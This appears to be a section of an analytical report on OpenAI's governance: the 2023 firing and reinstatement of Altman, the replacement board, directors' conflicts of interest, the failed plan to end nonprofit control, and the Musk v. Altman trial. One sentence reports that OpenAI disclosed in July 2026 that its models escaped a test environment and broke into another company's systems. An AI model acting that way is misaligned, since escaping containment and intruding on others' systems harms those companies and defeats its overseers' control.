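The day after the deal, Fortune (2023) commented, "Looks like the money won," and predicted that the episode would take OpenAI further from its "safety-first roots". The people who forced the reversal did have money at stake. Employees were waiting to sell shares, Thrive was waiting to buy them, and Microsoft had its investment to protect. The employees and Microsoft are the superstakeholders discussed earlier.

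Their leverage explains, as incompetence alone does not, why three directors gave up a majority they still held when no court or regulator had told them to. In a December 2023 interview with the Wall Street Journal, Toner accused the company of using an "intimidation tactic" to get her to restore Altman (Fortune, 2023).

Nadella denied demanding Altman's return. He testified that Microsoft had wanted clarity from the board, had tried to stabilize OpenAI, and had prepared to hire its employees in case that failed. His account may well be true, but the preparations alone were enough to change the board's position completely.

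The directors could threaten to let OpenAI collapse. At a meeting after the firing, the executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this could not be consistent with its mission. Toner replied that it could be. Sutskever, who attended, testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that his answer that week was "definitely 'No'". On paper, Toner had a point, because the nonprofit's duty was to humanity. If the company had become a danger, the board might have had to let it collapse.

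Once Microsoft offered to hire all of OpenAI's employees, the board could still destroy the company but could no longer stop the work. The researchers would have moved to Microsoft at the same pay and continued building the same systems for a corporation with ordinary shareholders and no charity in control. Letting OpenAI collapse, the board's last resort, would therefore no longer have served its intended safety purpose.

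Rosie Campbell, who worked on long-term safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed the letter only because she feared that without Altman her colleagues would end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. She left OpenAI in 2024 after it dissolved her team. The letter's 745 signatures show how little support the board had but little about why, since employees could have signed out of concern for safety, admiration for Altman or a wish to sell shares.

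Others had different reasons for backing Altman. Murati said OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Sutskever testified that he had not been worried about losing his equity that Saturday, but his lawyer stopped him from saying what it was worth. McCauley recalled hearing that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and telling them "There's been an evil coup." Toner later said many staff had feared retaliation if they did not back Altman.

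Employees also faced a problem similar to that of the small shareholder in Hart and Zingales's takeover example. Once most colleagues have signed, one employee's refusal does not save the company. It only leaves that employee in an empty office, or working for a returning chief executive they declined to support. So 97 percent of the staff can sign a letter like this even if fewer want what it asks for.

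There is good evidence that outside money made it possible for nearly the whole workforce to leave together, and that the board could not hold out against employees who had that option, whatever their motives. The evidence does not establish that greedy employees overthrew a safety board.

### Did the board defeat itself?

The directors also handled the firing badly before anyone had put pressure on them. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters". The directors relied on unchecked allegations and told almost no one in advance. When the staff asked what Altman had done, they had no example to give. Sutskever also misjudged how employees would react, saying he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way".

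The directors' worst mistake was not making sure that Murati would tell the staff the complaints were real. The plan needed her as interim chief executive, and much of the evidence came from her. According to Toner, Murati was not willing to serve unless the board could "legitimize" the decision, and seemed not to understand that she was the person who could do that. Toner called her "remarkably passive". Within three days, Murati and one of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman had taken his side.

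All of this fits WilmerHale's account of a personnel dispute that escalated. It also fits what Fried and Reiter say about guardians who answer to nobody, although they think the directors acted at least partly out of a belief that the safety mission required it.

It is unclear whether a more careful board would have succeeded. Such a board might have had the allegations investigated, given Altman a hearing, warned Microsoft and published its reasons. It could have done some of this without giving anything up. If the board had given a few concrete examples of its reasons on Friday afternoon, it might have kept the support of some staff and made it embarrassing for Murati to change sides.

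A proper inquiry was riskier than it sounds, because Altman would have learned of it. Sutskever kept the memo from him for that reason. The four directors also needed every vote, and Toner's seat was already under threat. In October she had published an article that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic. He thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported the idea. If someone friendly to Altman had replaced her, the four would have lost their majority. Acting in haste was a mistake, but the board might never have reached a vote if it had moved more slowly.

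The board's mismanagement explains how it lost nearly everyone's support in a weekend. In an ordinary company, that would have been embarrassing and might have led to a new chair. At OpenAI, the staff could leave and take the company's value with them, and the board had no way to keep them. Even if the board had handled the firing flawlessly, employees would still have had shares to sell and Microsoft would still have had a reason to want Altman.

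### Why candour matters for safety

Even if the firing was about trust, it had a bearing on OpenAI's safety constraints, because the directors had very little independent way of knowing what the company was doing. Although Murati described her own concerns as "completely management related", McCauley testified that she had joined the board "cautiously optimistic" about a structure designed to resist investors, but that it only worked if the company's leaders kept the board informed.

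The GPT-4 Turbo episode, as Murati described it, illustrates how much directors depend on accurate reports about safety. They cannot test a model for dangerous abilities themselves, so they can only ask whether the people who can test it have done so. If the chief executive says that the lawyers have waived the review, and it isn't true, then the directors vote, apply the Charter and exercise the nonprofit's legal control on a false premise. Directors who can't find out whether a model is dangerous have a safety problem, even if they don't think it is dangerous.

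This reconciles most of the testimony with WilmerHale's finding. The directors had no particular fear about a product, but they believed they could not do the job the structure gave them. They said so in nearly those words in their Sunday statement. At the trial, Sutskever linked Altman's conduct to safety, calling it "not conducive to safe AGI", as Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown* reports. A text from the week itself points the same way. Late on Sunday night or early on Monday, Murati told Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and just did not want his "hand on agi". She was reporting other people's views in the middle of a crisis, but she had no obvious reason to invent a concern about AGI.

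Not every quarrel about honesty in an AI company is a safety matter. Several of the complaints in Sutskever's memo were about office politics, such as who would run which research project. An executive who plays two deputies against each other may be a bad manager and still report accurately on safety tests. The complaints that matter here are about what the board knew of the release of ChatGPT, the safety processes and the deployment review.

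The outside directors also relied on executives under Altman for information, but could not count on those executives to support them after the firing. Murati and Sutskever could tell the board things that Altman would not, but they had to go on working with colleagues who wanted him back. Toner testified that after the firing, Murati "seemed totally uninterested" in telling her team that her own conversations with the directors had been a significant part of their decision. In March 2024 the new board set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors, which at least lets people report problems without exposing themselves to that pressure. Directors would still have to decide whether to act on a report when the same employees and investors opposed them.

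## How independent is the board that replaced it?

Adam D'Angelo is the only director left from the board that fired Altman. Under the deal that ended the crisis, Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary, took the third seat. Taylor had experience with board conflict, having chaired Twitter's board during its fight with Elon Musk over the sale of the company (Robison, 2024). OpenAI's board picks its own members, so everyone who has joined since was chosen by these three or by people they chose.

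### Arrivals and departures

Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after the WilmerHale review, and three new outside directors joined at the same time. Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) profiled the eight directors serving in June 2026, most of whom had made their careers running large institutions. Three more directors have joined since.

| Joined | Director | Background | AI safety expertise | Boards since October 2025 |
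|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crisis | Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, former technology chief of Facebook | Not a researcher; sits on the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | Both |
| November 2023 | Bret Taylor (chair) | Runs the AI startup Sierra, formerly at Salesforce | No | Both |
| November 2023 | Larry Summers | Economist, former Treasury Secretary | No | Both, until he left in November 2025 |
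| March 2024 | Sam Altman | OpenAI's chief executive | Not a researcher | Both |
| March 2024 | Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Oncologist, former head of the Gates Foundation | No | Both |
| March 2024 | Nicole Seligman | Lawyer, former general counsel of Sony | No | Both |
| March 2024 | Fidji Simo | Then chief executive of Instacart, formerly ran the Facebook app | No | Neither; left by October 2025 |
| June 2024 | Paul Nakasone | Retired general, former head of the National Security Agency | Cybersecurity; sits on the SSC | Both |
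| August 2024 | Zico Kolter | Heads machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University | Yes; chairs the SSC | Nonprofit only |
| January 2025 | Adebayo Ogunlesi | Founder of Global Infrastructure Partners, an investment firm | No | Both |
| July 2026 | David Vélez | Founder and chief executive of Nubank, a Latin American digital bank | No | Both |
| July 2026 | Robin Vince | Chief executive of the bank BNY, former chief risk officer of Goldman Sachs | No | Both |
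| September 2026 | Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center, adviser at a US government AI centre | Yes; sits on the SSC | Nonprofit only |

Neither departure looks like a purge. Simo became a senior OpenAI executive and had left that job too by August 2026, as Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*. Summers was withdrawing from public life after US lawmakers released his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, according to Metz (2025) in *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties*.

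The new board also guaranteed Microsoft a non-voting seat, as *OpenAI's new board members are now the boss of Sam Altman* reported, so that it could hear the kind of discussions it had known nothing about in November 2023. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, telling OpenAI that the new board's progress had made it unnecessary. Presumably it also did so because competition regulators in Europe and the United States were examining the partnership.

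OpenAI's announcements are a fair guide to what it wanted from directors. When Helen Toner joined, OpenAI (2021) cited her expertise in AI policy, and Greg Brockman praised her thinking about long-term risks. By March 2024, OpenAI was citing experience in leading global organizations and dealing with regulators. The company was founded out of fear of dangerous AI, but its board had no AI safety specialist from the November 2023 deal until Kolter joined in August 2024.

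Vélez and Vince fit the newer pattern. In *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, Dina (2026) read their appointment as preparation for a stock market listing, perhaps in 2027. OpenAI announced the appointment on July 21, 2026, the same day it disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. Christiano joined the board seven weeks later. So the board lost nearly all its safety expertise at once and then recovered some, rather than losing it steadily.

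### The same people on two boards

Before October 2025, the nonprofit's board also directed the company. The recapitalization gave the company a separate board, but the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, filled it with its own directors. Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long term AGI mission* lists the Foundation's nine directors at that point. All except Kolter also joined the company's board.

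| Date | Foundation directors | On both boards | Foundation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, after the recapitalization | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| November 2025, after Summers left | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| July 2026, after Vélez and Vince joined | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| September 2026, after Christiano joined | 11 | 9 | 2 |

Anyone on both boards has a charity director's duty and a PBC director's duty, which can conflict. If the Foundation wants its own engineers to check the company's models at the company's expense, its directors should ask for as much help as the mission needs, while the company's directors may object to the cost. Nine people would be on both sides of that negotiation. Not For Private Gain (2026), an update from the watchdog coalition behind the 2025 open letter, asks OpenAI to say whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers.

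The conflict should be smaller when the question is whether a model is safe. Under the October 2025 settlement, the company's directors must consider only the mission on safety and security issues, so their two duties should agree. But OpenAI has not published how it decides what counts as a safety issue.

Overlap also weakens the Foundation's strongest power, which is to replace the company's directors. If the company's board approved a reckless release, nine of the eleven people judging that decision would have been on the board that made it. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit tax law, thinks the settlement is better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mostly giving out grants. But in an interview with Stokel-Walker (2026) for *As Anthropic Goes Public*, she says of the overlapping directors that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

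OpenAI's *Our structure* defends the arrangement as a way "to avoid fragmented governance". This argument has some merit, because the 2023 board's main weakness was that it learned too little about the company. Directors who sit on the company's board at least see what its managers present there. Two entirely separate boards might have the same problem again, or spend their time fighting each other.

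A non-voting observer gets most of that information without taking on a duty to shareholders. Kolter is an observer on the company's board, and now Christiano is too. Christiano can hear the company's board discuss a release, vote on it as a member of the SSC, and vote again if it reaches the full Foundation board.

His appointment met a legal requirement for a second Foundation-only director, but it left nine directors on both boards. OpenAI had said that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving on the Foundation's board alone, which sounds as if an existing director would leave the company's board, reducing the overlap to eight. OpenAI added a new person instead. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the settlement's first year, calls this the bare minimum and suggests it may have been a public relations move.

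Christiano is still a stronger choice than the minimum required. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop the method of training models from human feedback. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at about 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years, and said he was not endorsing OpenAI's safety practices by joining.

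A commenter on the forum version of *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* took Christiano's appointment as a commitment not to speak honestly about AI companies. The statement's bluntness is some evidence against that, though it's easier to be blunt on the first day than after two years of confidential meetings. The appointment also limits his work advising the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where the OpenAI Foundation says he will recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

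The Foundation's staff add little independence from the company. In June 2026 the Foundation had no executive director. Wojciech Zaremba, who ran its AI resilience program, co-founded OpenAI, and the Foundation's director of operations was an early OpenAI employee. The finance chief and the head of life sciences came from outside OpenAI.

### Business on the side

Altman owns no OpenAI shares directly, but he confirmed in court that he has an indirect interest through Y Combinator, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. His fortune is in other companies, some of which do business with OpenAI. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) describes a document from the Musk trial that lists the value of his holdings in nine such companies at the end of 2025. The largest were $1.7 billion in the fusion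 company Helion, $633 million in the payments company Stripe, and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on anti-ageing drugs.

Helion is the most troubling case. Altman first invested in 2015. He testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for the deal. The two companies signed an agreement on future energy in 2024. According to press reports cited by the House Oversight Committee (2026) in a letter asking him about conflicts of interest, Altman later proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion at a valuation of roughly $35 billion. Investors had previously valued Helion at $5.4 billion. If Altman's stake had grown in proportion, it would have been worth about $11 billion on paper.

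So a chief executive with no direct equity in OpenAI could become much richer through a decision OpenAI makes. The 2019 limits on directors' stakes, as OpenAI described them, covered only stakes in OpenAI itself, so they did not stop a director from owning a large part of a supplier.

Altman said he was recused "on both sides" of OpenAI's 2024 deal with Helion and did not sign it. He left Helion's board in March 2026 as the companies explored a larger deal. His recusal seems to have been more limited in OpenAI's content deal with Reddit, in which he also held a large stake at the time. Musk's lawyer accused him of leading those negotiations. Altman replied that the board was to approve the final terms and that he "had other people in the room", which he called a standard corporate recusal.

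Even if the chief executive strictly recuses himself, his subordinates still have to judge a deal that might enrich him. Some OpenAI employees reportedly stayed out of an internal chat channel about the Helion investment because they worried that their comments might end up in court. Employees who are afraid to write down their doubts are a weak check on a deal, even if someone else signs the contract.

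OpenAI's contract with the chip maker Cerebras involves more people with a financial interest, but perhaps less temptation. Reuters put the deal at $10 billion, and *OpenAI Report Card* puts it at $20 billion. Altman's stake was worth $3.2 million, far less than his Helion holding. But Brockman and D'Angelo also held shares, according to the report card, and D'Angelo is supposed to be one of the independent directors.

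Taylor's problem is different because he runs a business, Sierra, in OpenAI's own field. In February 2024 he promised to recuse himself wherever the two companies' interests might overlap. Sierra has since become an OpenAI "Frontier Partner", according to *OpenAI Report Card*. If Taylor kept his promise strictly, he would have to miss much of the board's discussion of business strategy, even though he is its chair. *Not For Private Gain* points out that Vélez and Vince run companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website.

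OpenAI tightened its conflict of interest policy in March 2024, and the new board set up an audit committee to review the conflicts of directors and officers, including Altman. Outsiders can't tell how well this works. The House committee noted that OpenAI had not disclosed the details and asked for a briefing and documents. Under the settlement, a majority of the company's directors must be independent, but the board decides which outside interests disqualify someone. OpenAI calls every Foundation director except Altman independent. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to publish the standard it uses.

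Nobody has established that OpenAI accepted a bad deal to benefit a director. Altman denies the self-dealing claims, and the jury never ruled on them. The ten state attorneys general who asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to look into Altman's conduct were all Republicans, as is the chairman of the House committee, so politics may have played a part. But the 2023 directors were already troubled by how little they knew about Altman's investments, according to reporting in the House letter. The current board may know much more, but it hasn't shown this publicly.

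### Experience and detachment

The new board is much more independent than the old one by the usual test, which is whether directors also work for the company. Three of the six directors in November 2023 were executives, whereas Altman is the only executive among the current eleven. This makes the board harder to split, because the 2023 majority depended on Ilya Sutskever, an executive who changed sides within days.

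The new directors also know how large institutions handle a crisis. Seligman managed the aftermath of the 2014 Sony Pictures hack, and Nakasone commanded US military cyber forces. Directors with this experience would be less likely to fire a chief executive on unchecked allegations and then fail to explain why. In March 2024 Scott Bickley, an analyst quoted by CIO Dive, welcomed the change, saying "adults are now running the company".

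That remark assumes the board's job is to reassure customers. The old board's outside directors were there partly to be skeptical of the business, and two of the three, Toner and Tasha McCauley, did not run companies that did business with OpenAI. D'Angelo already had a conflict of interest in 2023, since Quora offered chatbots that competed with OpenAI's while buying access to its models (9to5Mac, 2024). The number of directors with such a conflict has since grown from one to at least four: D'Angelo, Taylor, Vélez and Vince.

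Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, complained in March 2024 that nobody on the new board could check Altman's technical claims. Kolter and Christiano have since filled much of that gap. But Mowshowitz did not think Altman controlled the board. He wrote that the new members had no known strong ties to Altman and might be harder to predict in a real crisis than a board of insiders.

### Could this board dismiss a chief executive?

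If simple majorities are enough, five of the company's nine directors could legally remove Altman as chief executive. If they refused, six of the Foundation's eleven directors could replace them with people who would. To use that power, a board usually needs a reason it can defend in public and someone to run the company the next day.

The second part may be harder than it was in 2023. The old board's plan failed largely because Mira Murati, the interim chief executive, would not support it. By August 2026 the natural stand-in was Brockman, who was running OpenAI's daily operations, according to Parekh. Brockman left with Altman in 2023. The House letter notes that he holds stakes in two startups that Altman backed and a share of Altman's family fund. He also disclosed an OpenAI stake worth about $30 billion, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *OpenAI president discloses his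 stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). The directors could bring in an outsider, but employees with shares could still threaten to leave, as they did in 2023.

Whether this board would try to fire Altman probably depends on the reason. These directors have dealt with problems like fraud or a hidden stake in a supplier throughout their careers, and if either were proven, keeping Altman might scare investors more than firing him. A warning that the company was taking too much risk with a profitable model would be much harder to act on, because the evidence would be technical and disputed, and waiting would usually look reasonable.

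The new board is publicly known to have judged Altman only once, after the WilmerHale review, when it expressed full confidence in him and gave him back his board seat. One person interviewed for the review told The Washington Post that the lawyers had offered no confidential way to share information. That is a single anonymous complaint, but if it's right, the board made it harder than necessary to hear bad news about him.

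Kolter and Christiano are the two directors best able to recognize a danger in a model, but neither has a vote on the company's board. To remove Altman through the Foundation, they would have to persuade four colleagues who sit on both boards.

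## Why did OpenAI try to end nonprofit control, and why did it retreat?

On December 27, 2024, thirteen months after the firing, the new board published a plan to give up its control of the company (OpenAI, 2024). The capped-profit company would become a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares, and the PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares at a value supported by independent financial advisers, and would hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science.

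OpenAI said its plan would make the nonprofit one of the best-funded in history. But as an ordinary minority shareholder, the nonprofit could not have chosen the company's directors, halted a release or fired the chief executive. OpenAI did not say whether the profit cap, the nonprofit's claim to AGI or the Charter's promise to help a safer rival would survive.

### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI tried to end nonprofit control mainly to raise more money. In 2019 it estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion. By late 2024 it was pointing to the hundreds of billions that large companies were putting into AI, and it said that investors at this scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". OpenAI was instead offering them a share of capped profits, with caps that varied by investor, which made the investment awkward.

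OpenAI also pointed to its rivals, arguing in an April 2025 court filing that every significant competitor could offer ordinary shares to investors and to the researchers it wanted to hire. The following month, OpenAI told California's attorney general that Elon Musk's xAI had raised more than $12 billion, and that Meta and Google planned to spend up to $65 billion and $75 billion on AI that year.

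These arguments support replacing capped interests with shares, but they do not explain why the nonprofit had to stop choosing the directors. Investors often buy ordinary stock in companies that somebody else controls, including Meta and Google, whose founders hold shares with extra votes.

Only one of the reasons OpenAI gave concerned control itself. It said the existing structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". This limit was real and intended, as the board could consider investors' interests only where doing so served the charity's purpose.

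OpenAI also said the structure made it hard for the nonprofit to do anything besides control the company. But the nonprofit made grants of more than $10 million in 2020 and $2.6 million in 2023 while it controlled the company.

The board crisis of November 2023 may have been another reason. Investors had seen four directors put the whole company at risk in a weekend, and ending the nonprofit's control of the business would have prevented a repeat. OpenAI did not give this as a reason, and there is no direct evidence that investors demanded the change.

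### Money with a deadline

Nearly three months before it published the plan, OpenAI had agreed to a financial penalty if it failed to restructure. On October 2, 2024, it closed a $6.6 billion funding round at a $157 billion valuation, the largest venture capital deal up to that time. Thrive Capital led the round, and Microsoft, Nvidia and SoftBank joined it. Investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI had not changed its structure within two years, according to Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024).

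Other accounts describe the penalty slightly differently. The Peak, a business newsletter citing documents seen by The New York Times, reported that the investment would turn into debt. OpenAI's court filing referred to investors "allowing redemption of invested funds with interest". The practical effect is much the same, because an investment the company must repay with interest is a loan. CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024, and repaying the round would have cost more than that.

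The next round had a shorter deadline and more money at stake. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) gives the terms of an agreement signed on March 31, 2025. SoftBank would invest up to $40 billion, and planned to pass $10 billion of it to co-investors. The first $10 billion arrived on April 15. A second payment of up to $30 billion was due in December, but SoftBank (2025) explained in its annual report that the payment would shrink to $10 billion if certain conditions were not met. The main condition was that OpenAI restructure by the end of the year, so missing the deadline would have cost OpenAI $20 billion.

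These terms are the clearest evidence so far of the steady pressure that drift requires. In December 2024 the board said it was still "evaluating" the structure with outside advisers. By then, keeping the structure would have given investors the right to reclaim $6.6 billion, and from March it would have cost far more. OpenAI told California that many potential investors had declined to join its recent rounds because of the structure, so the board may have had no better offer. Even so, by agreeing to these terms before it finished deliberating, the board made it very expensive to keep the existing structure.

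It is unclear how far the full board considered this. Critics asked the attorneys general to find out whether the board had formally approved a funding round that depended on the restructuring and, if so, what the directors knew at the time.

### The campaign against conversion

Opponents took their case mainly to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who were reviewing the plan. On April 9, 2025, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to block the restructuring, value the charity's assets properly and move them to charities independent of OpenAI.

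Two days later, twelve former employees asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. They called nonprofit control a "fundamental safeguard" against straying from the mission and "critical to OpenAI's ability to attract and retain talent". OpenAI was then arguing that its structure made hiring harder. Both may be right, since nonprofit control can attract a researcher even if capped shares put them off.

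Not for Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), published on April 17, made the fullest legal argument. Its signatories included ten former OpenAI employees, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, and the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who developed the theory of amoral drift.

The argument begins with the nonprofit's purpose, which is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), Delaware's Supreme Court held that people who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose. An action that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to it is beyond the charity's legal powers, even if directors with no personal interest have approved it. On this argument, the nonprofit could not give up control even at a fair price, because control over a leading AI company is a direct means of influencing how AGI turns out, and no amount of money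 could buy comparable control elsewhere.

This reasoning makes control itself a charitable asset. A Pennsylvania court treated control similarly in 2002, when the charitable trust that controls the Hershey chocolate company wanted to sell it. The state's attorney general sued to stop the sale, and the court thought that even an extra payment for control would be inadequate. *Not for Private Gain* makes a closer comparison, to a hypothetical charity for developing nuclear technology safely that sells the Manhattan Project in 1943 and spends the proceeds on other good causes.

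A defender of the plan could reply that money can also serve the mission, since a nonprofit with tens of billions of dollars could pay for safety research on a scale nobody has tried. But this defence was hard to make because OpenAI had promised to spend the money on health care, education and science. The plan also paid the nonprofit nothing extra for losing control. As OpenAI described it, the nonprofit would swap its economic interest in the company for shares.

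A harder objection is that nonprofit control may not have been worth much. The board used that control in 2023 and was defeated within five days. Not for Private Gain partly concedes the point, admitting that the safeguards had not stopped managers from trying to remove them and that OpenAI's alleged safety failings might suggest the structure did not work. It answers that when a company is breaking a commitment, the government should enforce the commitment rather than release the company from it. That argument is persuasive if someone is willing to enforce the commitment. Removing nonprofit control would have left even willing attorneys general with nothing to enforce against the company.

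The letter also includes a 2019 exchange in which someone online asked Greg Brockman why OpenAI had not become a PBC, the ordinary corporate form it wanted five years later. Brockman replied that OpenAI needed custom rules, including capped returns and "Full control to OpenAI Nonprofit".

### Musk's bid

Musk opposed the plan too, but he ran a competing company and stood to gain if OpenAI could not raise money. In February 2025 he led a $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets. His lawyers said he would withdraw it if OpenAI gave up its for-profit plan. OpenAI called the bid a "sham" and a pretext for disrupting its fundraising.

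Musk's bid could cause trouble whether or not it was sincere. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) recalls January press reports that the nonprofit would get a stake worth about $30 billion under OpenAI's plan. Charity directors who accept less than a third of a rival offer have to explain themselves to regulators. The two figures were not quite comparable, since Musk would have acquired control and OpenAI's plan put no price on control, but that omission was one of the critics' complaints.

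Later in 2025, OpenAI said the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion. Part of the increase reflected the company's rising value, so Musk's bid cannot account for all of it.

### The retreat

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The company would still become a PBC with ordinary shares and remove its profit cap. Board chair Bret Taylor wrote in OpenAI (2025) that the decision came "after hearing from civic leaders" and after talks with the two attorneys general. Altman told employees that OpenAI "is not a normal company and never will be" and gave the same explanation for the decision.

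Ten days later OpenAI's lawyers answered the April 9 petition in a letter to California. They denied that OpenAI had ever diverted charitable assets, arguing that the nonprofit's assets were mainly its stakes in the company, which it still held. They also denied that profits for investors and employees were improper, citing the Mozilla Foundation, a charity that controls the for-profit developer of the Firefox browser. They argued that Musk's bid was irrelevant because control was not changing hands.

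On May 15, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that it was "just not true" that OpenAI proposed to eliminate the nonprofit's control over its core work. That was correct by then, because OpenAI had changed its plan. But when the petitioners made the claim on April 9, it was a fair reading of the only plan OpenAI had published, under which the PBC would run the business.

The word "control" was also ambiguous. Since 2019 the nonprofit had owned the entity that managed the company, so its board could make the company's decisions itself. A controlling shareholder of a corporation normally has much less power. It elects the directors, may be able to remove them, and votes on major transactions, but the directors run the business.

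Not for Private Gain (2025), a follow-up letter of May 12, also pointed out that the power to fire PBC directors might not be enough for the nonprofit to protect the mission. PBC directors have to balance the mission against shareholders' interests, even if a charity appointed them. If the nonprofit fired directors for deciding that this duty required them to put profit first, their replacements would have the same duty and might reach the same decision. The letter asked for a rule in the PBC's certificate of incorporation that put the mission first. It also noted that no reported case had enforced a PBC's public benefit since Delaware created the form more than a decade earlier.

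At first it was unclear whether the nonprofit could dismiss the PBC's directors. In the May 15 letter, OpenAI promised that the nonprofit would have sole power to appoint them and could remove them at any time for any reason, and that the company could not be sold or change its mission without the nonprofit's consent. The October settlement gave fuller terms.

### What changed OpenAI's mind?

Pressure from the attorneys general is the best-supported explanation for OpenAI's retreat. OpenAI credited them, and they had the authority to challenge the plan in court. The deadlines that pushed OpenAI to restructure also gave them influence over how it did so. OpenAI stood to lose $20 billion from SoftBank if it did not restructure by the end of 2025, and a lawsuit could easily have lasted longer than that. Even an unsuccessful suit could therefore have done great damage to OpenAI's finances.

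The two offices' requests to OpenAI in the spring of 2025 are not public. Neither office sued OpenAI over the plan, and in April California refused to let Musk sue on the state's behalf. OpenAI may have retreated because it received a clear warning, or because it guessed that one was coming.

The civic leaders OpenAI thanked probably influenced the board mostly through the attorneys general. The petition and the open letter gave the two offices legal arguments, specific questions and evidence of wide public opposition. Nothing in the record shows that either document would have changed the board's decision without pressure from a regulator.

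Musk's role is harder to judge. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover by him. OpenAI was therefore discussing how to keep the nonprofit's votes well before May, and more to protect its existing leadership than for safety. Musk's lawsuit was another risk. On May 1, four days before OpenAI announced its retreat, a federal judge let some of the claims go ahead. The retreat didn't end the case, and Musk's lawyer said on the day of the announcement that the suit would continue.

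OpenAI also kept SoftBank's funding after the retreat. The restructuring closed in October 2025 with the nonprofit still in control, and SoftBank completed its commitment by paying the remaining $22.5 billion on December 26, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). So the largest investor did not need the nonprofit to give up control, or at least did not care enough to withhold its money. Some investors may have preferred the original plan, and the nonprofit's control was weaker than before. Still, SoftBank's payment suggests that OpenAI's need for capital justified ordinary shares but not the rest of the December 2024 plan.

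The nonprofit's board was supposed to guard its own powers, but it had published a plan to give them up, and there is no public sign that any director objected. For the question of drift, it matters that the correction came from public officials with no stake in the company, one level above the board on Rasmussen's ladder of control. They could intervene partly because OpenAI needed their acceptance for a transaction with a fixed closing date. OpenAI does not need their acceptance for an ordinary decision to release a model.

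### Musk v. Altman

Musk's lawsuit was the other attempt to get a legal ruling on OpenAI's change of form. Musk had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. He sued first in a California state court, then in federal court in August 2024. By the trial, he had two main claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman.

Musk's first claim was breach of charitable trust. A charitable trust exists when someone gives property for a particular charitable purpose and the recipient must use it only for that purpose. Musk argued that his donations had created one and that OpenAI breached it by becoming a business. His second claim was that the defendants had unjustly enriched themselves. He also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. OpenAI replied that nobody had promised it would remain a nonprofit forever and that the donations came with no conditions.

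Musk asked the court to unwind OpenAI's for-profit structure and remove Altman from its board. He also sought around $150 billion for charity (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). His damages expert attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations.

On May 18, 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, so they did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The law allowed three years for the trust claim, so he could not sue over harm from before August 5, 2021. The American Bazaar reported that the cut-off dates for the other two claims were August 5, 2022 and November 14, 2021.

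The dispute was about when the time limit for suing began to run. Musk said that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and OpenAI removed its profit caps. OpenAI replied that Musk had stopped donating directly in 2017 and that it had created the for-profit company in 2019. OpenAI was still describing investors' returns as capped in May 2025, which is hard to reconcile with Musk's account. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had twice refused to dismiss the case over timing because she thought this was a question of fact for the jury.

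The jury was only advisory, so the judge made the legal decision. She accepted the verdict the same day and dismissed Musk's claims, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) explains. She said there was so much evidence for the finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

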